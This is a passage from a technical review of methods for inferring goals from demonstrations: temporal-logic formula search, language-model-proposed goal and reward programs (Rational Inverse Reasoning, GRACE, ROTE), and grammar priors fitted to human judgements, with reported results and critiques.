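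The score in the last step, called the energy, is size + θ × surprise, as in the description-length prior above. With θ = 1, an automaton that is ten bits larger must make the demonstrations about 22,000 times more probable to have the same energy as a smaller one.

The program searches by simulated annealing. It always accepts a formula with lower energy than the current one, and it accepts an increase of Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T). The temperature T starts near 101 and falls by one each round, so an increase of 10 has about a 91 per cent chance of acceptance at the start and almost none at the end. Every ten rounds, the search returns to one of the best candidates so far.

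Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested the program on an 8 by 8 grid. In one test, it was given two complete demonstrations and had to find the whole task among all automata over the colours. In the other, it was given one unfinished demonstration and the rules about lava and recharging. They compared it with enumeration by size and with a version that chose the point of departure at random.

The guided search found much better automata in fewer rounds than either baseline. With one demonstration, it needed fewer than six rounds to find a probable automaton that included the drying rule. With two demonstrations, it had found by about round 15 that lava means failure, and the energy dropped sharply.

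The advantage in computing time is less dramatic:

| Test | Guided search | Random point of departure | Enumeration by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two complete demonstrations | 542 s | 764 s | 617 s |
| One unfinished demonstration, two rules known | 353 s | 464 s | 820 s |

The planner, which had to run again for every new automaton, took most of the time. Enumeration tried more distinct automata than the guided search, so comparing them by rounds, if anything, favoured enumeration. The evidence is still limited, since both tests used the same map and true task, and the baselines were simplified substitutes for earlier programs.

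The program counts size twice, first by proposing small automata and again by penalising size in the energy. The energy still correctly ranks the visited automata under the chosen prior. But the number of visits to an automaton does not measure its posterior probability, whereas in a correct random walk it would.

The basic method also assumes that no two actions have the same effect. If two do, the program may treat one as a departure from the demonstration and label the demonstrated behaviour itself a failure. The proposed remedy is to treat actions as equivalent until some candidate goal gives them different values.

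The method suits an observer who has one or two unlabelled demonstrations, a known environment and a planner fast enough to run hundreds of times.

### Longer formulas and unreliable traces

Exact methods struggle with long formulas, but many long goals are short rules joined by "and" and "or". Bathie and colleagues' program, Bolt, therefore starts by enumerating all formulas up to size 8. If none separates the successes from the failures, it stops adding temporal operators and only joins the formulas it has with "and" and "or".

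The joining step is a problem called Boolean set cover. The program represents each formula as the set of traces it accepts, then searches for a combination of these sets that contains every success and no failure. Suppose F yellow accepts all the successes and one failure, in which the robot crossed lava. G ¬red accepts all the successes and a different failure, in which the robot never recharged. Joining the two formulas with "and" keeps only the traces in both sets, which removes both failures.

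The full gridworld task suits this approach because the longest clause in its compact form, the drying rule, has eight symbols. The program could find each clause among the short formulas and then join the clauses, without searching through a trillion formulas of size fifteen.

When Bolt joins formulas, only their truth at step 0 matters, so many more formulas become interchangeable. Bolt also drops a formula if another of the same length or shorter correctly classifies every trace that it does. For each size, Bolt keeps the 100 combinations that classify the most traces correctly. If this fails, it splits the examples into smaller groups and joins the formulas it finds for each group. This procedure finds a combination whenever one exists, but not always the shortest.

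Checking every pair of formulas for such redundancy is slow, so Bolt uses a quick approximate check.

The benchmark has 15,595 tasks, with traces of 16, 32 or 64 steps and a limit of 60 seconds per task. Scarlet is the previous leading program for CPUs. The program for GPUs could not handle 64-step traces, so it was compared on fewer tasks.

| Tasks | Bolt | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| All 15,595, against Scarlet | 14,374 solved (92%) | 11,468 solved (74%) |
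| One success and many near-copies as failures, against Scarlet | 304 of 500 | 3 of 500 |
| "Visit all of these places", against Scarlet | 1,082 of 1,800 | 1,304 of 1,800 |
| 11,038 shorter tasks, against the graphics-processor program | 10,259 solved (93%) | 10,948 solved (99%) |

Bolt was more than 100 times faster than Scarlet on over 70 per cent of the tasks, and its formula was as short as Scarlet's or shorter in 98 per cent of cases. Bolt and the graphics-processor program both averaged about 2.5 seconds on the tasks they solved.

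All of these tasks come with correct labels, which an observer of demonstrations usually lacks. A program like Bolt could fit formulas to the guessed labels in Demonstration Informed Specification Search. This would probably save little time, because the planner takes up most of that search's running time.

Unreliable traces remain much harder. Fahim and colleagues replace each trace with a group of possible traces, and give each possible trace a yes-or-no variable that records whether the formula must classify it correctly. The solver tries to choose at least one trace from every group, and the user sets the share of groups it may skip.

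Four tests of the program used a simulated heating and cooling system with the rule "whenever the room is hot and occupied, the cooling is on at the next step". In three of them, the program returned "whenever the cooling is on, the room is occupied" after 6.5 to 27 seconds. That formula leaves out the temperature and reverses the direction of the rule. The fourth test took 73 seconds and produced a convoluted formula. On six common patterns, the program recovered part of the temporal structure in five cases but never the exact formula. An earlier program that treats the traces as reliable was faster but usually did worse.

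### Telling a failed search from a bad prior

An inference program can return a wrong goal because the search missed the right one or because the prior ruled it out, and the output looks the same in both cases. The simplest way to distinguish the two causes is to test the program on a task with a known goal, then score the known goal and the returned goal with the same prior and likelihood.

| Result | Likely fault |
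|---|---|
| The known goal has the higher posterior | The search |
| The returned goal has the higher posterior, but the known goal has the higher likelihood | The prior |
| The returned goal has the higher posterior and the higher likelihood | The likelihood, or too few demonstrations |

The six gridworld demonstrations are an example of a bad prior, because F yellow beat the full task only by having a higher prior. A program that returned F yellow would have searched correctly, so running it longer would not change the answer. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum test, the true formula had a worse explanation score and was also longer, so changing the penalty per symbol could not have made it win.

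Fahim and colleagues' results also suggest that the scoring can favor the wrong goal. For the pattern "x never happens" (G ¬x), their program returned ¬x, which only rules out x at the first step. The solver's task was to find the smallest formula within an error limit, so a shorter formula within that limit is a correct solution even when it is the wrong goal.

When nobody knows the true goal, the observer can check the search by repeating it from different starting points. If the runs end with different best scores, at least some of them failed. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum experiment, the best five-symbol formula under the action-based score scored −75.65, but at least six of the 20 runs ended with a worse five-symbol formula that scored about −75.16. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that they succeeded, because they may all have got stuck on the same inferior formula.

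Another test is to run the search longer. In the experiment with two complete demonstrations, stopping Demonstration Informed Specification Search after ten rounds would have missed the large improvement around round 15. If the best score is still improving when time runs out, the observer cannot yet conclude that the prior is at fault. A SAT-based program gives clearer evidence when it proves that no formula of a given size fits, but a timeout leaves open whether one exists.

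The observer can also shrink the problem, for example by removing propositions or limiting formulas to eight symbols, so that enumeration can finish and find the best formula. If the faster method misses that formula in the smaller space, it is unlikely to do better in the full space.

To test how much the result depends on the prior, the observer can keep every candidate the search visited, together with its likelihood, and recalculate the posteriors under other priors. This takes almost no time because the likelihoods stay the same. If the most probable candidate changes under priors that seem equally reasonable, the demonstrations do not determine the goal. But the test covers only the candidates the search visited, so a new prior may also require a new search.

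## Inferring goals written as Python programs

A temporal formula lists its propositions individually. If someone slides three circles to the left side of a table, the formula for that goal includes only those three circles, so on a table with five it leaves out the other two. A program can loop over all the circles on a table, so the same program works for both tables. It can also count objects, compare their sizes and choose a task based on what the scene contains.

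However, Python does not come with a usable prior. If a designer gave probabilities to its grammar rules, nearly all the random programs would crash, run forever or return something that isn't a goal. A preference for short programs is not enough either. "Move whichever object comes first in the list" takes less code than "move the red circle", and one demonstration may fit both equally well, but hardly anyone would mean the shorter one.

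Recent systems therefore use a language model to propose programs. The model is trained on a large amount of code and many descriptions of what people want, so it tends to propose sensible goals. This means that part of the prior is implicit in the model and not written down.

### From a scene to a task

Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, use this approach to teach a robot arm from one to three demonstrations. Their method has two languages. The lower one describes tasks to a planner and is a small part of LTL with three constructors:

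- Achieve(Φ): make all the facts in the set Φ true together.
- Sequence(g₁, …, gₘ): complete the tasks g₁ to gₘ in that order.
- Constrain(c, g): complete the task g while keeping the condition c true.

The upper language is Python. An "explanation program" receives the objects in a scene, with their properties and relations, and returns a task in the lower language. This one, in simplified code, puts the largest circle at the top and then the other circles on the left:

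```
def explanation(env):
    circles = [o for o in env if o.shape == "circle"]
    largest = max(circles, key=lambda o: o.size)
    others = {At(o, Left) for o in circles if o is not largest}
    return Sequence(Achieve({At(largest, Top)}), Achieve(others))
```

The second stage of the task involves two objects when there are three circles and five when there are six. Python does all the comparing and filtering before planning starts, so the planner only has to handle the three constructors, however complicated the program is.

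The program runs once, on the initial scene, so it can branch on whether a triangle is present but not on what happens later. The gridworld's drying rule depends on whether the robot gets wet along the way, so expressing it would require a Constrain clause and a scene description that records wetness.

### How rational the demonstration would be

The likelihood measures how sensible the demonstration would have been if the program's task were the demonstrator's goal. For each program, the system takes these steps:

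1. It converts the recording into a list of facts for each moment, such as "the mug is on the coaster".
2. It runs the program on the initial scene to get a task. If the demonstration did not complete that task, the program's likelihood is zero.
3. It splits the demonstration into high-level actions, such as picking up the mug and placing it on the coaster. This is the demonstrated strategy. The planner adds other strategies that would also have completed the task.
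4. For each strategy, the planner samples many detailed motions and combines their costs into one number, the free energy.
5. It gives each strategy a probability that falls as its free energy rises. The program does well if the demonstrated strategy is a probable one.

For N sampled motions with costs c₁ to c_N, the free energy of a strategy is

F = −(1/β) ln[(1/N) Σ exp(−β cⱼ)]

where impossible motions add nothing to the sum, and β measures how strongly the demonstrator prefers cheap motions. The probability of a strategy is proportional to exp(−β′F), where β′ measures how reliably the demonstrator picks good strategies.

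Free energy favours strategies that work with many motions over those that depend on one. Suppose one strategy has a single feasible motion out of ten, with cost 1, and another has ten feasible motions, each with cost 2. With β = 1, their free energies are 3.3 and 2. With β′ = 0.5, the demonstrator would pick the second strategy about 66 per cent of the time, even though its lowest motion cost is twice that of the first.

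The alternative strategies let the system distinguish means from ends. Suppose a demonstrator moves a blue box out of a corner and puts a red circle there. If the box was in the way, the goal "put the red circle in the corner" explains both moves. Otherwise, moving the box was wasted effort under that goal, and programs that mention the box gain support.

The zero in the second step is a strong assumption. A person who carries a mug to the coaster but never puts it down gives no support to "put the mug on the coaster". If one of three demonstrations fails, or the cameras record the wrong final position for an object, the zero rules out the correct program. By contrast, the maximum causal entropy model recovered the right goal from a single failed attempt.

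### The specificity term

The score must also reward specific programs, for the same reason as in the size principle. Suppose the demonstrator keeps a mug upright while placing it on a coaster. Most low-effort ways of placing the mug might tilt it at some point, so keeping it upright is good evidence that the demonstrator wanted it to stay upright.

To compute the specificity term, Zandonati and colleagues build a series of increasingly strict tasks, such as "put the mug down", "put it on the coaster" and "put it on the coaster, upright". For each consecutive pair, they sample motions for the less strict task and measure what share of them, weighted towards efficient ones, also satisfies the stricter task. The term is the sum of −ln(share) over the pairs. Sampling motions for the full task would not work, because if the task includes "keep the mug upright", the planner generates upright motions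 and the condition looks easy to satisfy.

Suppose that 1 in 20 ways of putting the mug down leaves it on the coaster, and 1 in 50 of those keeps it upright. The specificity is ln 20 + ln 50, or about 6.9, which favours the full task over "put the mug down" by 1,000 to 1. Estimating a share of 1 in 1,000 by sampling only from the weakest task would take thousands of motions.

The calculation drops a term for the weakest task because all the programs are supposed to share that task. But the paper's appendix recommends a weakest task that keeps the main goal. Programs with different main goals might then start from different weakest tasks, which would make their scores harder to compare.

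Favouring specific goals also favours requirements based on accidental regularities. If people carry mugs upright out of habit, each demonstration multiplies the odds of an "upright" requirement by 50 with the numbers above, and three multiply them by 125,000. A prior could counteract this, but the language model may make it worse. In one published example, the model added an upright constraint for utensils, partly because it would "lead to a higher rationality score". The constraint was correct in that case, but the same reasoning would also favour unnecessary constraints.

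### Results in two dimensions and on a robot

The search starts with a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. The model proposes several programs based on the demonstrations. The planner scores them and reports problems, such as a subgoal that the demonstrator completed in a different order. The model then revises the programs. Three rounds worked well in the 2D tests.

Those tests used 35 tasks in which an agent slides coloured shapes around a table. Twenty-five are mainly spatial, such as "put every circle in the middle". The other ten add ordering, counting or conditions, such as "put the odd-one-out by colour at the top-right corner". The comparison system used the same vision-language model to write and revise programs, but without the planner's scores. The table shows how often the inferred program produced the right behaviour in new scenes.

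| Tasks and demonstrations | With planner scores | Without | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, one demonstration | 30.4% | 18.7% | 11.7 points |
| Spatial, three demonstrations | 58.9% | 22.4% | 36.4 points |
| Algorithmic, three demonstrations | 24.0% | 14.5% | 9.5 points |

Two more demonstrations nearly doubled the full system's success on spatial tasks but barely helped the comparison system. The gain on algorithmic tasks is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

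Twenty-three people also described the tasks after watching the same videos. The system identified more tasks from three demonstrations than people did from one. It matched people's accuracy when it could offer five candidate programs, although each person gave only one answer.

The robot tests had four longer tasks, including sorting blocks into bowls of the same colour and stacking blocks in rainbow order. The system found the correct program for three of the four, whether it was given one demonstration or three. Its plans succeeded in new scenes 42 per cent of the time after one demonstration and 57 per cent after three. Zandonati and colleagues report gains of 34 and 28 percentage points over planning with a vision-language model alone.

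Removing the rationality score cut success after three demonstrations from 57 to 10 per cent. Since that is a 47-point drop, the 28-point gain must be relative to a stronger alternative, probably one of the versions that also withheld the reconstructed scene, which improved performance. Zandonati and colleagues think that, without the planner's scores, the model fitted its programs too closely to the particular scene. None of the alternatives found a correct program for any robot task, and their successes were coincidental.

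This is good evidence that the planner's score matters, though four tasks are too few to estimate its effect precisely. The figures also measure planning success, not the physical arm's performance. The arm sometimes missed or dropped objects, and it did not correct its plans while carrying them out.

### Programs that no planner can separate

Two programs that return the same task in every demonstrated scene get exactly the same likelihood, because the planner receives only the task. The instructions for the human study contain a good example. In a short clip, a blue box leaves the top-right corner and a red circle takes its place. The instructions list ten possible explanations, including:

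- move the red circle to the corner;
- move the circles there;
- move the "warm" coloured objects there;
- move everything that isn't a blue box there.

If the box and the circle are the only objects, at least six of the ten explanations give the planner the same task, so a better planner would not help distinguish them. The observer needs either a prior or another scene, such as one that also contains a red triangle. This may be why three demonstrations helped so much in the 2D tests, where the objects varied between scenes.

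### Reward code that separates two sets of states

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, infer a different kind of goal program. Theirs takes a state and returns a reward, and no planner checks how rational the demonstrations were. The search looks for code that gives high rewards to states from expert demonstrations and low rewards to other states, which come from random behaviour, other tasks or partly trained agents. The fitness of a reward function r is

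f(r) = average of ln D(s) over expert states + average of ln(1 − D(s)) over other states

with D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a|s)), where π(a|s) is the probability that the learning agent takes the action a in state s.

For example, suppose π(a|s) is always 0.5. A function that returns 3 for every expert state and −3 for every other state has a fitness of about −0.12, compared with about −1.5 for a function that always returns 0.

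A language model writes the first functions. The program then picks functions to revise, favoring fitter ones, and shows the model their code and some of the states they misclassify. It keeps the best functions for the next generation. In some tests, an agent also trains on the current best reward function, and the program adds the states the agent reaches to the "other" set. This exposes functions that let an agent earn reward without doing the task.

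In the MuJoCo tests, simulated bodies learn to move. The table gives average returns under the true reward. GAIL and AIRL are earlier methods that train neural networks to distinguish expert behaviour from the learner's.

| Body | Agent trained on the true reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GRACE with Qwen3-Coder | GAIL, 200 demonstrations | AIRL, 200 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
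| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

GRACE did worse than the neural methods on the humanoid, which has the most measurements per state. Sapora and colleagues suspect that language models struggle with long arrays of numbers.

In BabyAI, a set of small gridworlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball", GRACE used eight expert demonstrations per task and GAIL used 2,000. Agents trained on GRACE's rewards did at least as well as agents trained with GAIL on all 20 levels. A single GRACE reward function for many levels led to 92 per cent success, compared with 95 per cent for the true reward and 31 per cent for GAIL.

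Separating the two sets of states does not guarantee the right goal. GRACE's rewards reached perfect accuracy on BabyAI states held back for testing. Yet on a new level, "open the door matching the key", agents succeeded 35 per cent of the time with GRACE's reward and 79 per cent with the true one. On a level with two doors to open in order, GRACE often proposed rewards that ignored the order. Only the last state of each BabyAI demonstration counted as an expert state, and the only evidence of the order in that state is the agent's position.

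The Android tests used phone recordings of people setting a timer or using a stopwatch. The rewards again separated held-out states perfectly, and Sapora and colleagues used these rewards to train agents on three clock tasks in the AndroidWorld simulator. They report the agents' success only as a learning curve averaged over the three tasks.

The expert recordings came from the Clock app and the others from apps such as Calculator, so a function that only checked which app was open would have separated them. The published timer reward goes further by reading the requested time from the instruction and comparing it with the digits on the screen. The model could also discard expert states it classified as irrelevant, so its assumptions about the task affected both the data and the code.

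GRACE relies on these assumptions instead of a simplicity prior, and its fitness function does not penalize length. Sapora and colleagues attribute its success with few demonstrations to the language model's priors and reasoning. They also argue that writing rewards as code limits overfitting. But the code can still be long. The timer reward has more than 200 lines, and a prior that made a program ten times less probable for each extra symbol would practically rule it out.

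An explicit penalty is easy to add. Memery and Subr (2026), in *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, use a similar search to write programs that detect events such as collisions, and subtract penalties for length and running time from the fitness. (Their system also writes reward programs, but from goals stated in words.)

### Programs for behaviour

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents ROTE, a system that infers a program mapping what an agent observes to its next action. The program leaves out the agent's goals. For example, "follow the wall clockwise" describes a patrol but not its purpose.

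A language model proposes up to 30 programs. The likelihood assigns probability 1 − ε to the action a program predicts and divides ε equally among the others. With six actions and ε = 0.1, each wrong prediction makes a program 45 times less probable relative to one that predicted correctly. The system then predicts the next action by a weighted vote among the programs.

In a gridworld with scripted agents, ROTE predicted 52 per cent of actions correctly over several steps, compared with 34 per cent for a language model asked directly for the next action. For human players, the figures were 33 and 18 per cent. In a household simulator, where the task was to predict which tool an agent would use next, the figures were 54 and 33 per cent.

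On average, ROTE predicted human players about as well as other people did. It did better than people on some repetitive routines, such as moving in an L shape, and worse on goal-directed tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

Jha and colleagues also tested transfer by having ROTE watch a scripted agent for 20 steps, then predict its next ten actions in a different layout without revising its programs. ROTE's accuracy fell but stayed higher than that of every other method tested, including a system that infers goals and beliefs. The comparison with that system is weak evidence against inferring goals, because the system scored zero with two of the three language models in the main tests.

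A behaviour program should transfer better when the agent follows a fixed routine, and a goal program should transfer better when the agent adapts its route to reach the same result. For example, if a new wall blocks the way to the charger, the behaviour program "go left, then up" fails, while a planner given the goal "reach the charger" finds another route. A behaviour program also represents habits and mistakes without treating them as things the agent wants, and it predicts quickly because it needs no planner. The human results fit this distinction, but neither paper compares the two kinds of program on the same tasks.

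### Writing down the real prior

Rational Inverse Reasoning computes a program's final score by adding an optional length term to its log likelihood. Without that term, all programs in the final pool have equal prior probability, and all programs outside it have probability zero. The prior therefore depends mostly on how programs are chosen for the pool.

If the model proposes a program with probability q on each try, the chance that it appears at least once in M independent tries is 1 − (1 − q)ᴹ. The robot setup used five programs per round and the 2D tests used three rounds, which together would give at most 15 tries. A program with q = 0.1 would then have a 79 per cent chance of entering the pool, compared with 14 per cent for q = 0.01 and 1.5 per cent for q = 0.001. The rounds are not actually independent, because the planner's feedback changes later proposals.

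The prompt changes q, so it is part of the prior too. In the 2D tests, the prompt includes an instruction to write short, general programs, along with nine examples. One example puts a grey box in the top-left corner and then a red box in the bottom-right. A similar test task puts the boxes at the top-left and then the circles at the bottom-right. The comparison system received the same prompt, so the measured gains are fair, but both systems might do worse on tasks that are less like the examples.

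The way a system counts its samples matters as well. Suppose that three programs fit the demonstrations equally well, and the model proposes them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The same proposals can lead to quite different posteriors:

| Counting rule | Move the red circle | Move the circles | Move the red objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each different program counts once | 33% | 33% | 33% |
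| Each sample counts once | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Each sample counts in proportion to the model's probability for it | 78% | 20% | 2% |

Without its length term, Rational Inverse Reasoning follows the first rule if the pool contains no repeats and the second if it does. ROTE is closest to the third. It samples programs from the language model and then uses the model's probability for each program's text as the prior, so the model's probabilities count twice.

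ROTE's prior also depends on the behaviour it is supposed to precede, because the model receives the agent's history before writing programs. The likelihood then counts that behaviour again, which can make the system overconfident. Jha and colleagues found that shorter programs predicted better, even though their likelihood doesn't depend on length. Length does affect their prior, which multiplies one probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) and so tends to fall as a program gets longer.

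An observer who wants to use a chosen prior p(E) can correct for the proposals by giving each sampled program E the weight

p(E) × likelihood of E / q(E)

where q(E) is the probability of proposing E with the demonstrations in view. For p(E), the observer could use a length penalty, a prior fitted to goals that people have written, or the model's probability for the program when it sees only the list of available functions. The correction is exact only if q(E) is known, and it cannot restore a program that the model never proposes.

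*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses a prior that is easier to state. A language model reads a description of the situation and lists the agent's possible goals and beliefs. The system gives these equal prior probability, and a separate program does the Bayesian inference. The agent's behaviour therefore affects only the likelihood, but the observer is again limited to a fixed list, which the language model writes for each situation.

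### Changing only the prior

The ablations in Rational Inverse Reasoning remove the planner's score, the scene description or the proposed strategies. None varies the length term alone, so they don't show how much the prior contributes. Replacing the language model doesn't isolate the prior's effect either, because a different model may also be better at writing working code. ROTE's best accuracy on scripted agents ranged from 31 to 52 per cent across three language models, and some of that difference may come from programs that crashed.

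As with formulas, a cleaner test keeps the candidates and their likelihoods fixed and varies only the prior:

1. Collect candidates from many runs and several prompts, and add the correct program by hand if it is missing.
2. Run every candidate on a large set of varied scenes, and group those that always return the same task.
3. Calculate each group's likelihood once, from the original demonstrations.
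4. Calculate the posterior under several priors, such as equal probability for each group, a length penalty, and the language model's probabilities without the demonstrations.
5. Compare the winning programs in new scenes, chosen so that the leading candidates return different tasks.

In the clip with the red circle, a length penalty favours "move the red objects" over "move the red circle", because the second program needs an extra condition. A language model used as the prior might assign the second a higher probability. If the new scene also contains a red triangle, only the first program moves it, so the test shows how the choice of prior affects the robot's behaviour.

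## Fitting the grammar and prior to human goals

So far, the weights in a goal prior have come from a designer or, indirectly, from a language model. They could come from people instead, and which data to collect depends on the purpose. An observer needs to know how common each goal is among people to infer someone's goal correctly, but needs to know which goals people attribute to others to predict what a human onlooker would conclude. These can differ. For example, if a man always visits the bank before the market only out of habit, onlookers might think he cares about the order.

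### Desires built from "and", "or" and "then"

Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires*, studied which goals people attribute. Their grammar joins places or objects with "and" (in any order), "or" and "then". For example, three sequences satisfy the desire "((coffee and milk) or tea) then scone": tea, then a scone; coffee, milk, then a scone; and milk, coffee, then a scone.

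In their model, an agent with a given desire chooses a sequence with probability proportional to exp(U/τ). U is the reward for satisfying the desire minus the cost of getting there, and τ controls how often the agent makes a poor choice. The agent therefore tends to take an efficient route. The likelihood of a route is its probability summed over all the sequences that satisfy the desire. The prior penalises long expressions.

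Thirty-three people looked at 19 pictures of an agent's route among three places. Eight showed one day and eleven showed two. For each picture, people rated three possible desires from 0 to 10. The model's predictions correlated with their ratings at 0.92, compared with 0.80 for an alternative model that kept the same grammar and prior but gave the same likelihood to every desire the route satisfied.

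One picture shows why the alternative model, which drops the size principle, did worse. The agent visits A and then C, which are equally close to the start. "A then C" and "A and C" are equally long, so they have the same prior. But an agent who wants "A and C" could equally well visit C first, so the route is only half as probable under that desire. The full model therefore gives "A then C" odds of about 2 to 1 over "A and C", or about 4 to 1 if the agent repeats the route on a second day. People also favoured the ordered desire, and more strongly after two days. The alternative model rated the two desires equally in both cases. By contrast, dropping the size principle had not made predictions worse in Bazigaran and Sohn's number game.

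Both models use the compositional grammar, so the experiment does not test whether people use a grammar instead of a list of goals. Participants rated only desires that the full model had ranked in its top three, and could not suggest a goal of their own.

*Compositional desires as compositional programs* (Velez-Ginorio, 2021) added two experiments. In one, the agent stopped partway to its last destination. In the other, an agent serviced machines in a factory, and people judged what the maintenance procedure was. The first row below appears to be a new analysis of the 2017 data.

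| Task | People | Pictures | Correlation, full model | Correlation, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete routes | 33 | 19 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Unfinished routes | 30 | 16 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Factory procedures | 30 | 20 | 0.96 | 0.06 |

The alternative in the last two rows rules out desires that the route has already contradicted but otherwise gives effort almost no weight. If the agent has visited B and is walking towards C, "B then A" remains plausible under this alternative. People did not find it plausible, because walking towards C would be a detour on the way to A.

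All these comparisons change the likelihood but not the prior. They are good evidence that people consider effort, but they provide little evidence about whether the length penalty is right. The thesis also shows how much the penalty depends on notation. Its published syntax has operators only for "or" and "then", although people rated desires such as "A and C". So "A and C" becomes "(A then C) or (C then A)", which has seven symbols instead of three. If each extra symbol divided the prior by e, "A then C" would start with a 55 to 1 advantage over "A and C" that it would not have if "and" were an operator. Velez-Ginorio points out that a different syntax would lead to different judgements, but does not test one.

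### Working back from answers to weights

A researcher can estimate a prior by running Bayes' rule in reverse. With invented numbers, suppose people who see the agent visit A and then C believe "A then C" three times as strongly as "A and C". The likelihood accounts for a factor of 2, so the prior must favour "then" by 1.5 to 1. The model then predicts odds of 6 to 1 after a second identical day. If people stay at 3 to 1, no choice of weights can fit both answers, and the likelihood must be wrong. A single judgement cannot separate the prior from the likelihood, but a series of them can. (Ratings from 0 to 10 are not probabilities, so a real study also needs a rule for converting them.)

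Most of this work has used rules for classifying objects, not goals. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, avoided choosing weights by treating every setting of them as equally probable and averaging over all the settings. Their grammar builds definitions from alternatives joined by "or", each of which is a list of conditions joined by "and". The averaged prior of a rule F is

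P(F) = the product over Y of B(c_Y + 1) / B(1)

where Y runs over the kinds of slot in the grammar, c_Y lists how often F uses each option for that slot, and B is the multivariate beta function.

Averaging has the side effect of favouring rules that reuse a feature. Suppose there are two features, and the first has an unknown weight w, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance of drawing the first feature twice is the average of w², which is 1/3. The chance of drawing the first and then the second is the average of w(1 − w), which is 1/6. In one of their examples, replacing one of four different features with a repeat makes a rule 2.7 times as probable without changing its length. A goal prior built this way would favour goals that repeat the same few propositions.

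The model explained 98 per cent of the variance in a classic experiment on learning categories, with only one fitted parameter, the chance that an example is misleading. In a harder test, Goodman and colleagues showed 47 students drawings of three to six amoebas that belonged to a species and two that did not. Each amoeba had seven yes-or-no features. The students then classified all 128 possible amoebas. With its parameters fixed in advance, the model gave the students' answers a geometric mean probability of about 0.66, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Rules that used only one or two features best explained most students' answers. But the model averages over the weights, so these results do not show which weights suit people best.

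### Comparing sets of operators

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, did fit the weights to people. They asked 1,596 people to work out the meaning of "wudsy", an invented word for some of the shapes in a set. People saw 25 sets, judged each shape and then saw the right answers. The word had one of 108 meanings, from "circle" to "the same shape as a blue object". The analysis went as follows:

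1. Choose a set of operators and leave their weights unknown.
2. Search for rules that a learner might find probable at some point in the experiment, and keep them as a finite list.
3. For trial values of the weights, noise and memory loss, calculate how often a Bayesian learner would say "wudsy" for each shape.
4. Compare these predictions with people's answers, adjust the values and repeat.
5. Score the fitted grammar on a second sequence of examples for each meaning, which played no part in the fitting.

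The table shows some of the results for meanings that need only "and", "or" and "not". The middle column gives the gap in log likelihood on the second sequences.

| Grammar | Gap to the best | Variance in answers explained |
|---|---|---|
| And, or, not, implies, if and only if | 0 | 88% |
| And, or, not, if and only if | 8 | 88% |
| "Or" clauses joined by "and" | 36 | 89% |
| "And" clauses joined by "or" | 47 | 89% |
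| And, or, not | 130 | 87% |
| "Not both" as the only operator | 519 | 84% |
| The best grammar without its preference for short rules | 2,825 | 77% |
| Similarity to earlier examples, with no rules | 7,338 | 55% |

Removing the preference for short rules worsened the fit more than five times as much as replacing the best operators with "not both", which makes even simple rules awkward to write. The order of the top four grammars changed when Piantadosi and colleagues repeated the analysis, so the data don't establish which is best. The ranking also depends on the measure. The grammar with only "and", "or" and "not" was better than the top one at predicting which meanings people found hard, explaining 70 per cent of the variance compared with 60 per cent.

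"If and only if" mainly helps shorten rules such as "a circle or blue, but not both". That rule has nine symbols when written with "and", "or" and "not", but four when written as "not (circle if and only if blue)".

The fitted settings also suggest that the grammar priors were overconfident and that a flatter prior fits people's beliefs better. Flattening can change which goal an observer infers. With the four-proposition grammar's original prior, the gridworld observer favors F yellow over the full task by about 1,100 to 1 after the six demonstrations. If the observer flattens that prior by taking the square root of every probability and rescaling, it favors the full task by about 1,800 to 1.

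For the wider set of meanings, the grammars that best fitted people's answers included "there exists" and "for all" over objects. F ("eventually") and G ("always") are the same quantifiers applied to the steps of a trace, which is some reason to include them in a goal grammar. But the participants judged static shapes, so the weights fitted to their answers about "wudsy" may not suit goals that unfold over time.

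### Games that people invent

Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, collected goals that people had made up. Participants explored a simulated child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and furniture, then invented a game for one player with a scoring system. They described the game in ordinary language and could play and revise it. The researchers excluded games that broke these rules, along with six that were unclear and two that were too complex to model, leaving 98. They also recorded 382 traces of people moving around and playing in the room.

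They translated each game by hand into a program. Every program has "preferences", which describe what the player should do, and a scoring rule. It may also have instructions for setting up the room and a condition for ending the game. In simplified code, the preference for throwing a ball into a bin is

```
(then
  (once (agent_holds ball))
  (hold (and (not (agent_holds ball)) (in_motion ball)))
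  (once (in bin ball)))
```

Here "once" matches a single moment and "hold" matches a stretch of consecutive moments. If "flying" means the ball is moving and nobody is holding it, a similar LTL formula is F(held ∧ X(flying ∧ (flying U binned))). The formula only checks whether a successful throw occurred, whereas the program can count throws and award points for them. An interpreter turns each program into a reward machine and runs it on a recorded trace.

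The games reflected common sense about objects. People threw balls and stacked blocks, and nobody asked the player to stack balls. The programs contain 126 different temporal structures, such as "once the agent holds something", not counting differences in the objects mentioned. The five most common account for almost half of all occurrences, but 63 structures appear only once and make up about 12 per cent of occurrences. By the Good–Turing estimate, the next structure someone uses has about the same chance of being new, so an observer who knew only the structures seen so far would miss about one in eight.

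### Learning what makes a game human-like

As a baseline, Davidson and colleagues set each grammar rule's probability to its frequency in the 98 games, but the resulting programs were poor. Such a grammar generates each part without regard to distant parts, so a program can define a throwing game and then award points for something else.

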